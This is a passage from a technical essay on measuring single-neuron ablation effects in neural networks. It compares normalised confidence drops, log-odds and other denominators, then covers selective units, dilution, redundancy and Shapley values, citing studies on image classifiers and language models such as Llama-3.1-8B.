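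With more than two answers, the log-odds compare the chosen answer with all the others combined, so the researcher doesn't have to pick an alternative. In the earlier example, the margin between Paris and Rome doesn't reflect the rise of Lyon, but the log-odds of Paris fall from 2.31 to −0.05.

Log-odds also have weaknesses. A fall in confidence from 0.99999 to 0.9999, which hardly any user would notice, changes the log-odds by 2.3, as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.09. If ablating a neuron only shrinks the logits, the neuron also gets a higher score on inputs where the model is already confident. Halving a margin of 8 lowers the log-odds by 4, while halving a margin of 2 lowers them by only 1. Once the margin exceeds about 17, software that uses 32-bit numbers may round the probability to exactly 1, which makes the log-odds infinite. Calculating them directly from the logits avoids this.

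So log-odds are better for measuring how strongly a neuron pushes for or against an answer, and raw drops are better for predicting a visible change in the output. The normalised drop is somewhere between them. Its main advantage is that "ablation removed a third of the model's confidence" is easier to understand than a change in nats.

### Making the normalised drop safer

The simplest precaution is to leave out inputs on which the intact model has little confidence. Yavuz did this by requiring a logit margin of at least 1, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.73 if the model considers only two answers. The threshold should apply to the intact confidence p, never to the ablated confidence p′, because filtering by p′ would select inputs by their result. The results then cover only confident inputs, so they will miss a neuron that matters only when the model is unsure. The threshold also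 doesn't correct for saturation.

Another option is to report the median over inputs. If five normalised drops are 9%, 10%, 11%, 12% and −200%, the mean is −32% and the median is 10%. Yavuz reports medians with confidence intervals calculated by repeatedly resampling the questions. However, the median would be 10% even if the −200% reflected something real about the neuron.

Publishing p next to each score lets readers recover the raw drop. If a table lists a normalised drop of 50% with p = 0.002, for example, readers can see that the raw drop is only 0.001. Yavuz recommends reporting the intact margin with margin-based scores too, because in his results it affected more than the size of the effect. He tested whether patching separate subsets of a 12-neuron group could each make the model prefer the intermediate answer to a two-step question. Among the cases where patching the whole group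 did this, such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 with an intact margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. This pattern is tentative because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, but it suggests that a percentage without its baseline can hide why a neuron appeared replaceable.

### Other denominators

Other studies divide the effect of an ablation by something other than p.

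| Denominator | What it corrects for | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Intact confidence, p | Different starting confidences | p near 0 |
| Intact logit margin | How far the answer is from changing | Margin near 0 |
| Effect of ablating a whole group | How much the group matters | Groups with little effect |
| Original task performance | Different levels of ability | Tasks on which guessing scores well |
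| Spread among random neurons | How sensitive a layer is to any ablation | Few random neurons, or a few with very large effects |
| Effect of mean-ablating the same neuron | How much the neuron matters at all | Neurons with almost no effect |

Yavuz divides the fall in logit margin by the intact margin, so a score of 1 marks the point at which the preference switches. No fixed value of the normalised confidence drop marks that point, because a 50% loss of confidence may or may not change the answer. The intact margin measures how far the model is from changing its answer, so the same fall in margin gives a higher Yavuz score when the model was already close to changing it.

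His experiment on capital cities shows how much the denominator can matter. He first counted a subset of the 12 neurons as effective if zeroing it removed at least half of the intact margin. None of the 4,096 subsets met this standard, which isn't surprising, since zeroing all 12 removed only 27%. He then divided the same measurements by the effect of zeroing all 12, so a subset needed to remove only about 13.5% of the margin to reach the 50% threshold. Under this standard, every question had at least 15 effective subsets that would fall below the threshold if they lost any neuron.

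#### Task performance

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, divide the fall in a model's performance by its original performance:

(P_original − P_ablated)/P_original × 100%

Researchers ran Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on medical documents, ranked the neurons by average activation, and zeroed the top ones. They then tested the models on medical question answering and text generation. Zeroing the top 1% lowered performance by 20% on average, the top 5% by 62.6%, and all of the neurons by 93%. Because the neurons were zeroed in groups chosen for high activation, these figures don't indicate what one neuron contributes, or whether the selected neurons matter more for medicine than for other subjects.

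Dividing by the original score made it possible to combine tests with different scales, including accuracy on multiple-choice questions and a measure of word overlap for generated text. But it treats a score of zero as no ability, when guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gives an accuracy of 25%. If a model with an accuracy of 72% loses everything it knows about the subject and guesses, its relative drop is only 65%. A drop of 93% therefore suggests that the models often stopped giving usable answers, rather than losing only their medical knowledge.

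The same issue affects confidence. Suppose a model with no information would give each of four options a probability of 0.25. Ablating a neuron that supplied all the information would then cause a normalised drop of 72% on an input with p = 0.9, but only 38% on one with p = 0.4. Subtracting the chance level from the denominator would fix this where that level is known, but it would make the ratio even less stable when confidence is just above chance.

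Tanwar and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned for instructions or medicine were more robust to zeroing the top 1% than the models they came from. Part of this difference may come from dividing by the starting score, which fine-tuning generally raised. A loss of 16 percentage points is a 20% drop for a model that starts at 80% and a 25% drop for one that starts at 64%. Listing the losses in percentage points as well would show how much of the difference remains.

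#### Random neurons

A researcher can also compare a neuron's drop with the drops from ablating other neurons, rather than with the model's confidence p. If ablating 100 random neurons from the same layer gives an average drop of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a neuron with a drop of 0.05 lies (0.05 − 0.001)/0.01 = 4.9 standard deviations above the average. Unlike dividing by p, this corrects for a layer in which any disturbance does damage.

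Dividing by the average effect of the random neurons is much less reliable than dividing by their spread, because that average is often close to zero. The post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes an experiment that steers a model by changing the activations of 100 selected neurons instead of ablating them. The selected neurons shifted a logit by 11.06 and random ones by 0.05, which the post reports as a specificity ratio of 221. If the random neurons had shifted the logit by 0.01, the ratio would have been 1,106, even though the selected neurons' effect was the same.

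The standard deviation can also mislead if most neurons in a layer do almost nothing and a few do a lot. A value of 4.9 standard deviations may then not be rare, and the result will depend on whether the random sample included one of the influential neurons. Reporting the neuron's rank among the randomly sampled neurons makes no assumption about how the effects are distributed.

#### The effect of ablating the same neuron

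A neuron's own ablation effect can serve as the denominator when the thing under test is a description of the neuron. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a project at OpenAI, had GPT-4 write short explanations of what activates individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. A language model then used each explanation to predict, or simulate, the neuron's activation on new text. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give the formula for the project's ablation score:

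1 − (average divergence with simulated activations)/(average divergence with the mean activation)

Each divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the outputs of the altered and intact GPT-2 XL. This is a variant of KL divergence that gives the same result whichever distribution comes first. If replacing the neuron's activations with their mean causes a divergence of 0.020, and replacing them with the simulated ones causes a divergence of 0.005, the score is 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1, a simulation that changes the output as much as the mean does scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

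If the output depends linearly on a neuron's activation, and squared changes in the output are used instead of the divergence, mean ablation has an average effect of w²σ². Replacing the activation a with a simulated activation s has an average effect of w² times the average of (a − s)². The weight w cancels in the score, leaving the share of the activation's variance that the explanation accounts for. The denominator thus removes the neuron's importance from the score, which makes explanations of weak and strong neurons comparable. The normalised confidence drop, by contrast, is supposed to measure that importance.

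The formula averages the divergences over the text before dividing. Passages on which the neuron has little effect therefore contribute little, whereas averaging separate ratios would give them as much weight as any other passage. But the score is still unstable for a neuron that has almost no effect on any text. It also takes a lot of compute to calculate, and Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation between simulated and real activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

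### Average Drop in image explanation

The formula for the normalised confidence drop is well established in research on image classifiers, though there it usually evaluates heatmaps. A class activation map is a heatmap of the regions in an image that support a class. To produce one, a researcher multiplies each feature map in a late convolutional layer by a weight and adds up the results. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) calculated the weights from gradients and then tested the heatmaps as follows. It multiplied each image by its heatmap, so that only the highlighted regions remained clearly visible, and gave the result to the classifier. If Y is the confidence on the full image and O the confidence on the masked one, then

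Average Drop = average over images of max(0, Y − O)/Y × 100%

A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a 50% drop. On the ImageNet validation images, the Average Drop was 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for the older method Grad-CAM. Lower is better because the masking removes the parts of the image that the heatmap didn't highlight. In ablation, by contrast, a large drop indicates that the removed part was important. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), which explains face-recognition models, darkens the highlighted regions instead, so a higher Average Drop is better. Readers therefore need to know which part of the image was removed to interpret the number.

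The max in the formula turns every rise in confidence into a zero. This stops a normalised drop of −200% from cancelling several positive drops, but it also biases the average upwards. If masking changes the confidence at random, by +10% on half of the images and −10% on the other half, the Average Drop is 5%. In ablation, clipping can hide most of a neuron's effect. Replacing B with its mean in the toy network gives a normalised drop of 10% on input 1 and −76% on input 2. The ordinary average is −33%, but the clipped average is +5%.

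*Grad-CAM++* therefore also counted the images on which confidence rose. This count ignores how large the rises are, and it doesn't always rank methods in the same order as Average Drop. On another image collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ had a lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM, 19.5% against 28.5%, but confidence also rose on fewer images, 19.0% against 21.4%.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) exposed a more serious problem in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. They made a deliberately useless heatmap, Fake-CAM, that highlights the whole image except for one corner pixel. On 50,000 ImageNet images with the VGG-16 classifier, its Average Drop was 0.15%, compared with 26.1% for the best real method. Fake-CAM also raised the confidence on 45.5% of the images, more than any real method did. The changes in confidence were presumably tiny, and almost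 half happened to be positive.

This result comes from comparing heatmaps that keep different amounts of the image. Dividing by p doesn't cause it, since the raw drop would also have been close to zero. Poppi and colleagues propose a combined score that also penalises heatmaps for highlighting too much, and Fake-CAM scores close to zero on it. An ablation study could similarly produce a large drop by removing as many neurons as possible. Single-neuron ablation avoids this by removing one unit each time, but comparisons between groups need groups of equal size. Average Drop is still used despite these problems, and the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists it among the standard measures of whether a heatmap is faithful to the model.

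### Ablation-CAM and the missing comparison

The closest relative of the normalised drop for single units is Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, proposed in response to criticism of gradient-based heatmaps. It sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the effect on the class score as that map's weight in the heatmap. Both *Cluster-CAM* (2023) and *Feature Activation Map* (2023) state the weight of feature map k as

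(y − yₖ)/y

where y is the intact score for the class and yₖ is the score without that feature map. If the score is a probability, this is exactly the normalised confidence drop of one unit.

Dividing by y doesn't change which regions stand out within one image, provided y is positive, because it scales all the weights, and so the whole heatmap, by the same factor. The division would matter only if someone compared the weights between images.

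Dividing by y can give misleading scores if y is a logit instead of a probability. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if the top logit was 2, a fall of 1 becomes a drop of about 8% instead of 50%. If y is negative, the division also reverses the sign of every weight, so a unit that supports the class appears to oppose it. It is safer to calculate a normalised score from probabilities, or to divide the fall in logit margin by the intact margin as Yavuz does, because neither score changes when a constant is added to all logits.

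According to *Cluster-CAM*, another heatmap method, Score-CAM, masks the image with one feature map at a time and subtracts the score of a baseline image from the score of the masked one. It doesn't divide the difference by the original score. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) points out that nobody has systematically worked out which expression for the weights is best for a given task.

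No published study appears to have ranked the same neurons by raw and by normalised confidence drop and tested which ranking is more useful. The closest evidence is Yu and Ananiadou's comparison of probability with log-probability, which slightly favoured log-probability. It isn't a direct test, because they scored each neuron at its own layer, so the starting probability differed between neurons even on a single question. In ordinary ablation, the starting probability for a given question is the same for every neuron.

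A direct test would take little compute. A researcher could average both scores over half of the inputs, take the neurons that appear near the top of only one list, and ablate them on the other half. If the aim is to find neurons whose loss changes the model's answers, the better score is the one whose neurons change more answers when ablated. Without such a test, the preference for the normalised drop rests on the argument for equal shares, which is weakest for the unlikely answers to which the normalised drop is most sensitive.

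## Average drops and neurons that serve few inputs

An average over a dataset can hide a neuron that matters a great deal on a few inputs. For example, ablating one neuron might lower the confidence by 0.5 on 1 input in 1,000 and change nothing on the others, while ablating another lowers it by 0.001 on every input. The first neuron's average drop is 0.0005, half that of the second.

| Score | Specialist | Generalist |
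|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Square root of the average squared drop | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| Largest drop | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Share of inputs that lose more than 0.1 | 0.1% | 0% |

The generalist ranks first by average drop but last by every other measure. Positive and negative drops can also cancel in an average, but neither neuron here has a negative drop.

Which neuron is more important depends on the purpose. If the goal is to shrink a model while preserving its average confidence, the specialist is the better one to delete, because deleting it lowers the average half as much. If the goal is to preserve the model's answers, the specialist is the better one to keep, because a drop of 0.5 will often change the top answer, while a drop of 0.001 can do so only if two answers are almost tied. Importance may also depend on what the inputs are about. If the specialist handles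 questions about drug overdoses, those questions may matter more than all the other inputs, even though they make up only one in 1,000.

A different mix of test inputs can reverse the ranking. If the specialist's inputs make up a share f of the test set, its average drop is 0.5f, which exceeds the generalist's when f is above 1 in 500. At the original share of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 500 inputs has a 61% chance of containing none that the specialist affects, and a sample needs about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

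### The dispute over selective units

In 2018 two groups of researchers reached different conclusions about whether units that respond mainly to one class of image are important. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. If these are 3 and 1, the selectivity is 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1. They then zeroed each unit and recorded the effect on the loss over the test images.

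Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was used to compare how selective units were with how much damage removing them did. It was 0.095 for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing others.

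Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying a network through the inputs that most activate its units could mislead researchers. They were cautious about generalizing this because they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as textures. Their selectivity index also gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class, so they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts that information, and got similar results.

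However, when all classes have the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops for each class. A drop of 23 percentage points on one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the single-unit ablations and also measured the drop in accuracy for each class. They used two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet and the 365 scene classes of the Places dataset.

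One unit in AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

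Zhou and colleagues confirmed that ablating more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less. But it also tended to cause a larger maximum class drop, the accuracy drop for the most affected class. They concluded that the two findings are compatible, and that it is worth studying what selective units respond to because those units matter for particular classes.

This result counters the claim that studying selective units is misleading, but it doesn't show that removing them causes more errors in total. The maximum class drop favours selective units because it counts only the worst-affected class. If removing either of two units causes 20 errors, the unit whose errors all fall in one class has the larger maximum. The networks also differed. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation, a way of rescaling activations during training, in their convolutional networks. Zhou and colleagues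 found that adding it to AlexNet made individual units less specific to classes, so the two groups might have seen somewhat different results even if they had used the same measure.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether removing a random direction from a layer does as much damage as removing a single unit. They rotated the layer's activations at random, zeroed one coordinate and reversed the rotation, which removes a weighted mixture of units. Removing single units caused larger maximum class drops, so class-specific information was concentrated in individual units to some extent. But several units contributed to each class. When they removed the most damaging units for a class one by one, accuracy on that class fell by about 28% after five units and by more than 40% after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

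The more classes there are, the more an average drop can hide a large effect on one class. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed single units from a small network that classified the ten handwritten digits and had 20 units in its first hidden layer. One unit mainly affected the digit 1, but removing it still lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. With ten equally common classes, misclassifying every example of one class can lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, compared with 0.1 points with 1,000 classes.

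The maximum class drop doesn't show whether any class improved. In the same network, removing another unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Reporting the smallest class drop as well as the largest would show such gains.

### When the largest drop is noise

The largest drop in accuracy across many classes will usually be positive even if a unit has no special role. Suppose an ablation makes 2% of all images go from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, at random and regardless of class. The expected drop is zero for every class. But with 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, as in the ImageNet validation set, there is about a 77% chance that at least one class loses 10 percentage points or more.

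A researcher can solve this by finding the worst-affected class on half of the images and then measuring that class's drop on the other half. In the example, the expected drop on the second half is zero, whichever class came out worst on the first.

Zhou and colleagues used the same validation images to choose the worst class and to measure its drop, so their maximum class drops are probably somewhat too large. But noise is unlikely to explain the main result. The Places validation set has 200 images per class, so random changes would typically produce a maximum class drop of 10 points only if an ablation changed whether the network was correct on more than a fifth of all images.

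A second experiment makes noise an even less likely explanation. They trained AlexNet on Places five times from different random starting weights, then fitted a simple classifier to units from three of the networks. The classifier used measures such as a unit's selectivity to predict which class would lose the most when that unit was removed. On units from the other two networks, it picked the right class out of 365 in 38–39% of cases. Such measures couldn't predict the worst-affected class if it were a matter of chance.

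### Strong and weak activations

If a neuron's effect is concentrated on few inputs, the natural place to look is where its activation is highest. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much of the effect lies there. They zeroed the units of a ResNet-50 classifier one at a time and calculated each unit's impact on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

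impact = ½ × [(correct before − correct after)/(total correct) + (loss after − loss before)/(total loss)]

Here "correct" is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise, and the totals are those of the intact network over all images. They then ranked the images by the unit's activation. Their Top Impact measure is the sum of the absolute values of the impacts over the highest-ranked images, divided by the same sum over all images.

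| Images with the highest activations | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

On average, a unit's top 100 images accounted for about 7.6 times as much of its effect as 100 random images would, but only 1.5% of the total. This is consistent with the results on Places, because a unit can have a large effect on a few images and small effects on many others. If ablating a neuron lowers the confidence by 0.5 on one input in 1,000 and by 0.001 on each of the other 999, those 999 inputs account for two-thirds of its total effect.

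The figures may understate how concentrated a unit's effect is on a few images, because small changes add up instead of canceling when their signs are ignored, and because zeroing a unit removes its constant offset on every image. Repeating the measurement with mean ablation would show how much of the widespread effect comes from that offset.

A neuron's weaker activations can reflect a separate role. One unit in the last group of layers responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A researcher who ablated it only on its top images would miss any effect on images of dog-like animals.

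### Context-specific neurons in language models

Some neurons in language models mostly affect one kind of text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes ablating a neuron that is active on French in a model with 70 million parameters. The loss on French sequences rose by 8% on average, while the loss on other text almost stayed the same. If French made up 1% of a test set, the overall loss would rise by only about 0.08%. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the corresponding increase on French was 0.2%, so ablating a neuron may have little effect even on the text that activates it.

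Ablating a selective neuron doesn't always do much damage, even on the inputs it detects. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) reports that mean-ablating one neuron in a Pythia model raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. But of the 229 neurons tested that had reliably detected German at some point in training, most had no noticeable effect on the loss for German or English. This supports the original scepticism about selective units more strongly than the image experiments did, because the researchers measured the damage on German text, which the neurons detect. Redundancy is one possible explanation for the lack of effect.

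More recent work also finds effects that depend on the input. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, mean-ablated neurons one at a time, only in the final layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models, and calculated the average absolute change in loss separately for rare and common tokens. On rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons had clearly more influence than the smooth decline among lower-ranked neurons would predict, but no such group stood out on common tokens. They excluded the very rarest tokens because the results for those were unstable.

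*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that one neuron can strongly affect a narrow task. Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and multiplied the activation of a neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 (zero ablation) to 2. In most cases, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. They had chosen the neuron for its high estimated effect on this kind of question, and the result does not show its average effect on ordinary text.

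Such inputs can be rare, as Shilov and colleagues found for a group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". The group passed their tests on 20,339 of about 10 million prompts (0.2%), and nearly all of those 20,339 ended in "an". On a separate sample of prompts ending in "an", zeroing six of the group's neurons caused a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually caused almost none. If the divergence were 5 on 0.2% of prompts and zero on the rest, the average would be only 0.01. Zeroing the six neurons also had little effect on some prompts that ended in "an", for example where the text was a stock phrase such as "to give you an example".

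In another group, which copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37 on prompts where the group was active. But the researchers had already zeroed most of the other MLP neurons in the same layers, so ablating this neuron in the intact model might have a smaller effect.

Other experiments on groups of neurons gave mixed results. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing neurons associated with a language or culture mainly worsened predictions for that language or culture, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing neurons selective for agents, the people or things that perform an action, raised one of four models' overall score for identifying roles in a sentence from 5.4% to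 11.2%. Only 20.8% of the test items were agents, so the overall score mostly reflected other roles. The scores were very low and came from single training runs, so they are weak evidence about the neurons, but they illustrate how a common category can dominate an average.

The language-model results therefore support both sides of the 2018 dispute. Some neurons have large effects that would not show up in an overall average, but a neuron that responds selectively to a context is not necessarily important in that context. Oikarinen and Weng divided a single neuron's effect between strong and weak activations for images, but none of these language-model experiments did so.

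### Measuring a specialised neuron

For a ReLU neuron under zero ablation, the average drop splits exactly into two parts:

average drop = (share of inputs on which the neuron is active) × (average drop on those inputs)

If the specialist is active only on the inputs it affects, its active share is 0.001 and its average drop on those inputs is 0.5. Reporting both numbers distinguishes it from the generalist, which is active on every input and has an average drop of 0.001. With only the drop on active inputs, a reader couldn't tell how often the neuron matters.

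The split also saves compute. Zeroing a neuron that is already at 0 changes nothing, so a researcher can run the intact network on a million inputs, record which inputs each neuron is active on, and ablate it only on those. For the specialist neuron, this takes about 1,000 ablated runs instead of a million. In a language model, a neuron counts as active on an input if it is active at any token position that the ablation overwrites.

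A gated neuron is rarely at exactly 0, and mean ablation slightly changes even an inactive ReLU neuron. In these cases, the researcher can sort inputs by the distance between the neuron's activation and the replacement value, and test a sample from each range. Weighting each range's average drop by its share of all inputs gives the overall average. The ranges with small distances need to be included because they may account for much of the total effect, as in ResNet-50.

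Percentiles of the drop are also useful if they go far enough into the tail. The specialist neuron's median and 99th-percentile drops are both zero. The share of inputs whose confidence drops by more than a stated amount, such as 0.1, is easier to interpret.

Text has no fixed list of contexts comparable to the classes in an image dataset. A researcher can sort text by language, subject, document type or next token, and the choice affects the result. One of the groups found by Shilov and colleagues promotes the word "each" only when it begins the phrase "each other", so averaging over every occurrence of "each" would dilute the group's effect. If a researcher finds such a context by looking at the inputs with the largest drops, they should measure the effect on new examples of it, because the original ones were selected for having large drops.

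## Width and redundancy: why one neuron's drop can be small

Even on the inputs a neuron responds to, ablating it may barely change the output. One argument holds that in large models, which have hundreds of thousands of neurons, such a small drop is weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant. If the neurons divide the work among themselves, each contributes too little to notice (dilution). If several do the same work, the others can still do it when one is ablated (redundancy).

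A small drop correctly reflects a small contribution under dilution, but under redundancy the drop can be zero even for a neuron that could produce the answer by itself. Later components may also restore part of the lost effect after an ablation, though a drop can be small without this.

### Dilution

If N neurons contribute equally to a logit margin M, and their contributions add up, removing one lowers the margin by M/N. For a margin of 10 logits and the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, this is about 0.00002 logits. The noise floors in Yavuz's experiments were more than 5,000 times as large. The drop in confidence is even smaller, about one billionth, because with two answers a margin of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995, where the softmax curve is almost flat.

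Normalising doesn't remove the effect of N. Dividing the lost margin by M leaves 1/N, and dividing the confidence drop by p changes almost nothing when p is close to 1. If GPT-2 Small had the same margin and its neurons also contributed equally, each of them would appear about 12 times as important as a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B.

| | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 458,752 |
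| Margin lost per neuron, in logits | 0.00027 | 0.00002 |
| Share of the margin lost | 0.0027% | 0.0002% |
| Loss relative to the model's average neuron | 1 | 1 |

To compare models of different sizes fairly, we therefore need to measure each neuron's drop relative to other neurons in the same model, for example by its rank or against the drops from random neurons. A neuron that contributed ten times the average would stand out equally in both models. Percentile ranks cover different numbers of neurons in each model, so the top 1% contains 369 neurons in GPT-2 Small and 4,588 in Llama-3.1-8B. If the drops are too small to measure, these comparisons don't help, because the ranking would mostly reflect rounding errors.

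Equal contributions are also an extreme assumption. As long as contributions add up, the average drop in margin is M/N, however unevenly they are distributed. Suppose 55 neurons each add 1 to the margin and 45 each subtract 1. The margin is 10 and the average drop is 0.1, but removing any one neuron changes the margin by 1. Dilution therefore guarantees a small average drop in a large model, but individual neurons can still have large effects.

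### Two neurons with the same function

Redundancy can make a drop zero even in a tiny network. Take one with two possible answers and the margin

m = 4 × max(h₁, h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. The margin is 4 and the confidence is 0.982. Zeroing either neuron leaves the maximum at 1, so the confidence doesn't change. Zeroing both lowers the margin to 0 and the confidence to 0.5. Each neuron has a drop of zero, but together they have a drop of 0.482. Normalising can't correct this, because zero divided by anything is still zero.

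A network of ReLU neurons can compute max(h₁, h₂) exactly as h₁ + ReLU(h₂ − h₁) when the activations are never negative. Training may not produce this exact arrangement, but any later function that levels off once its input is large enough behaves similarly.

If the activations differ slightly, ablation measures only what one neuron adds beyond what the other would supply. With h₁ = 1.1 and h₂ = 1, the margin is 4.4. Removing the first neuron lowers the margin by 0.4, and removing the second doesn't change it. The gradient shortcut does worse, because it estimates a loss of 4.4 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, although the two are nearly interchangeable.

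The effect of ablation also depends on the replacement value. Suppose both neurons have an activation of 1 on the same half of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Zeroing one of them never changes the margin. Replacing its activation with the mean, 0.5, has no effect when the other neuron is active, but raises the margin from 0 to 2 when both would normally be 0. This shows that the network uses the neuron's activation, but a researcher who tests only inputs on which the neuron is active would miss this effect.

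Redundancy can mislead anyone who prunes a network by single-neuron scores. The two redundant neurons both score 0, so each looks safe to delete, but deleting both removes the entire margin. Measuring the scores again after each deletion avoids this mistake, because the remaining neuron's score rises from 0 to 4 once the other is gone.

To tell dilution from redundancy, a researcher can compare the loss from ablating a group with the sum of the losses from ablating its members one at a time. Under pure dilution the two are equal. In the example with the maximum, the joint loss is 4 and the sum is 0.

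### Necessity, sufficiency and fair share

A neuron's "importance" can mean at least three things. Single-neuron ablation measures its necessity, which is the margin the network loses when only that neuron is missing. Its sufficiency is the margin the network gains when the whole group has been ablated and only that neuron is restored. Its fair share is the part of the total margin that should be attributed to it, usually defined as its Shapley value, a concept from game theory.

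The Shapley calculation starts with every neuron in the group ablated and restores them one by one. A neuron's Shapley value is the rise in the margin when that neuron is restored, averaged over all possible orders. In the example with the maximum, whichever neuron is restored first raises the margin by 4, and the other adds nothing. Each neuron comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

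*Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies the general formula to neurons:

φᵢ = (1/N) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

Here v(S) is the network's score when only the neurons in the set S are intact. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out neuron i, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Two neurons that always add the same amount get the same value, and a neuron that never adds anything gets zero. The values sum to the score with all neurons intact minus the score with none intact.

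The next table compares one neuron's scores under four ways of combining two neurons, both with an activation of 1.

| Margin | Necessity | Sufficiency | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2h₁ + 2h₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × max(h₁, h₂) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 × min(h₁, h₂) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 4, whatever the neurons do | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Necessity alone can't distinguish a redundant neuron from an irrelevant one, since both score 0. The Shapley value can, but it is 2 whether the neurons' effects add up, the neurons can replace each other, or they work only as a pair. Necessity and sufficiency together distinguish all four cases.

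Researchers have used Shapley values to score neurons because neurons rarely act independently. *HINT* (2022) uses them instead of a classifier's weights to score how much each neuron contributes to recognising a concept. It notes that a neuron that is useless by itself can still score highly if it greatly improves accuracy in combination with others. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) proves that, if ablation means setting activations to 0, a neuron whose activation is already 0 on an input has a Shapley value of 0 for that input. The score therefore distinguishes a neuron that is inactive on that input from one whose contribution others can replace.

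The Shapley value doesn't solve dilution. If the margin is 4 times the maximum over 100 neurons that all have activation 1, each neuron has a Shapley value of 0.04. In general, if the margin is M with all N neurons intact and 0 with none, the average Shapley value is M/N, as in the additive case. A neuron with a value of zero may still matter, because it may help in some combinations and harm in others. The formula also gives networks with almost all of their neurons missing as much weight as nearly intact ones. In a large language model, many of those heavily ablated networks would produce nonsense, so the average may describe the behavior of broken models rather than that of the working model.

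### Six neurons for words after "an"

The neurons that Shilov and colleagues found to promote vowel-initial words after "an" are a real example of redundancy. Removing six of them together, each from a different layer between layers 2 and 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, caused a median KL divergence of 4.99. Across the 8,000 test prompts, the intact model gave its top word an average probability of 0.57, and removing the six neurons changed that probability by an average of 0.42. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial", which doesn't fit after "an".

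The researchers tested whether the six neurons were sufficient on the same prompts. They zeroed all 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers except these six and four others that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and the median divergence was only 0.053. When they zeroed the six as well, it was 3.15. So the six neurons are necessary as a group, and nearly sufficient for what their layers contribute to this prediction. They are not sufficient for the whole prediction, because the attention layers and all the other MLP layers stayed intact.

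Shilov and colleagues then tested every possible subset of the six on 100 prompts for which the group had already passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency. They started from a network with most of the other MLP neurons in the six layers set to zero, rather than removing single neurons from the intact model.

| Neurons kept out of the six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
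| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
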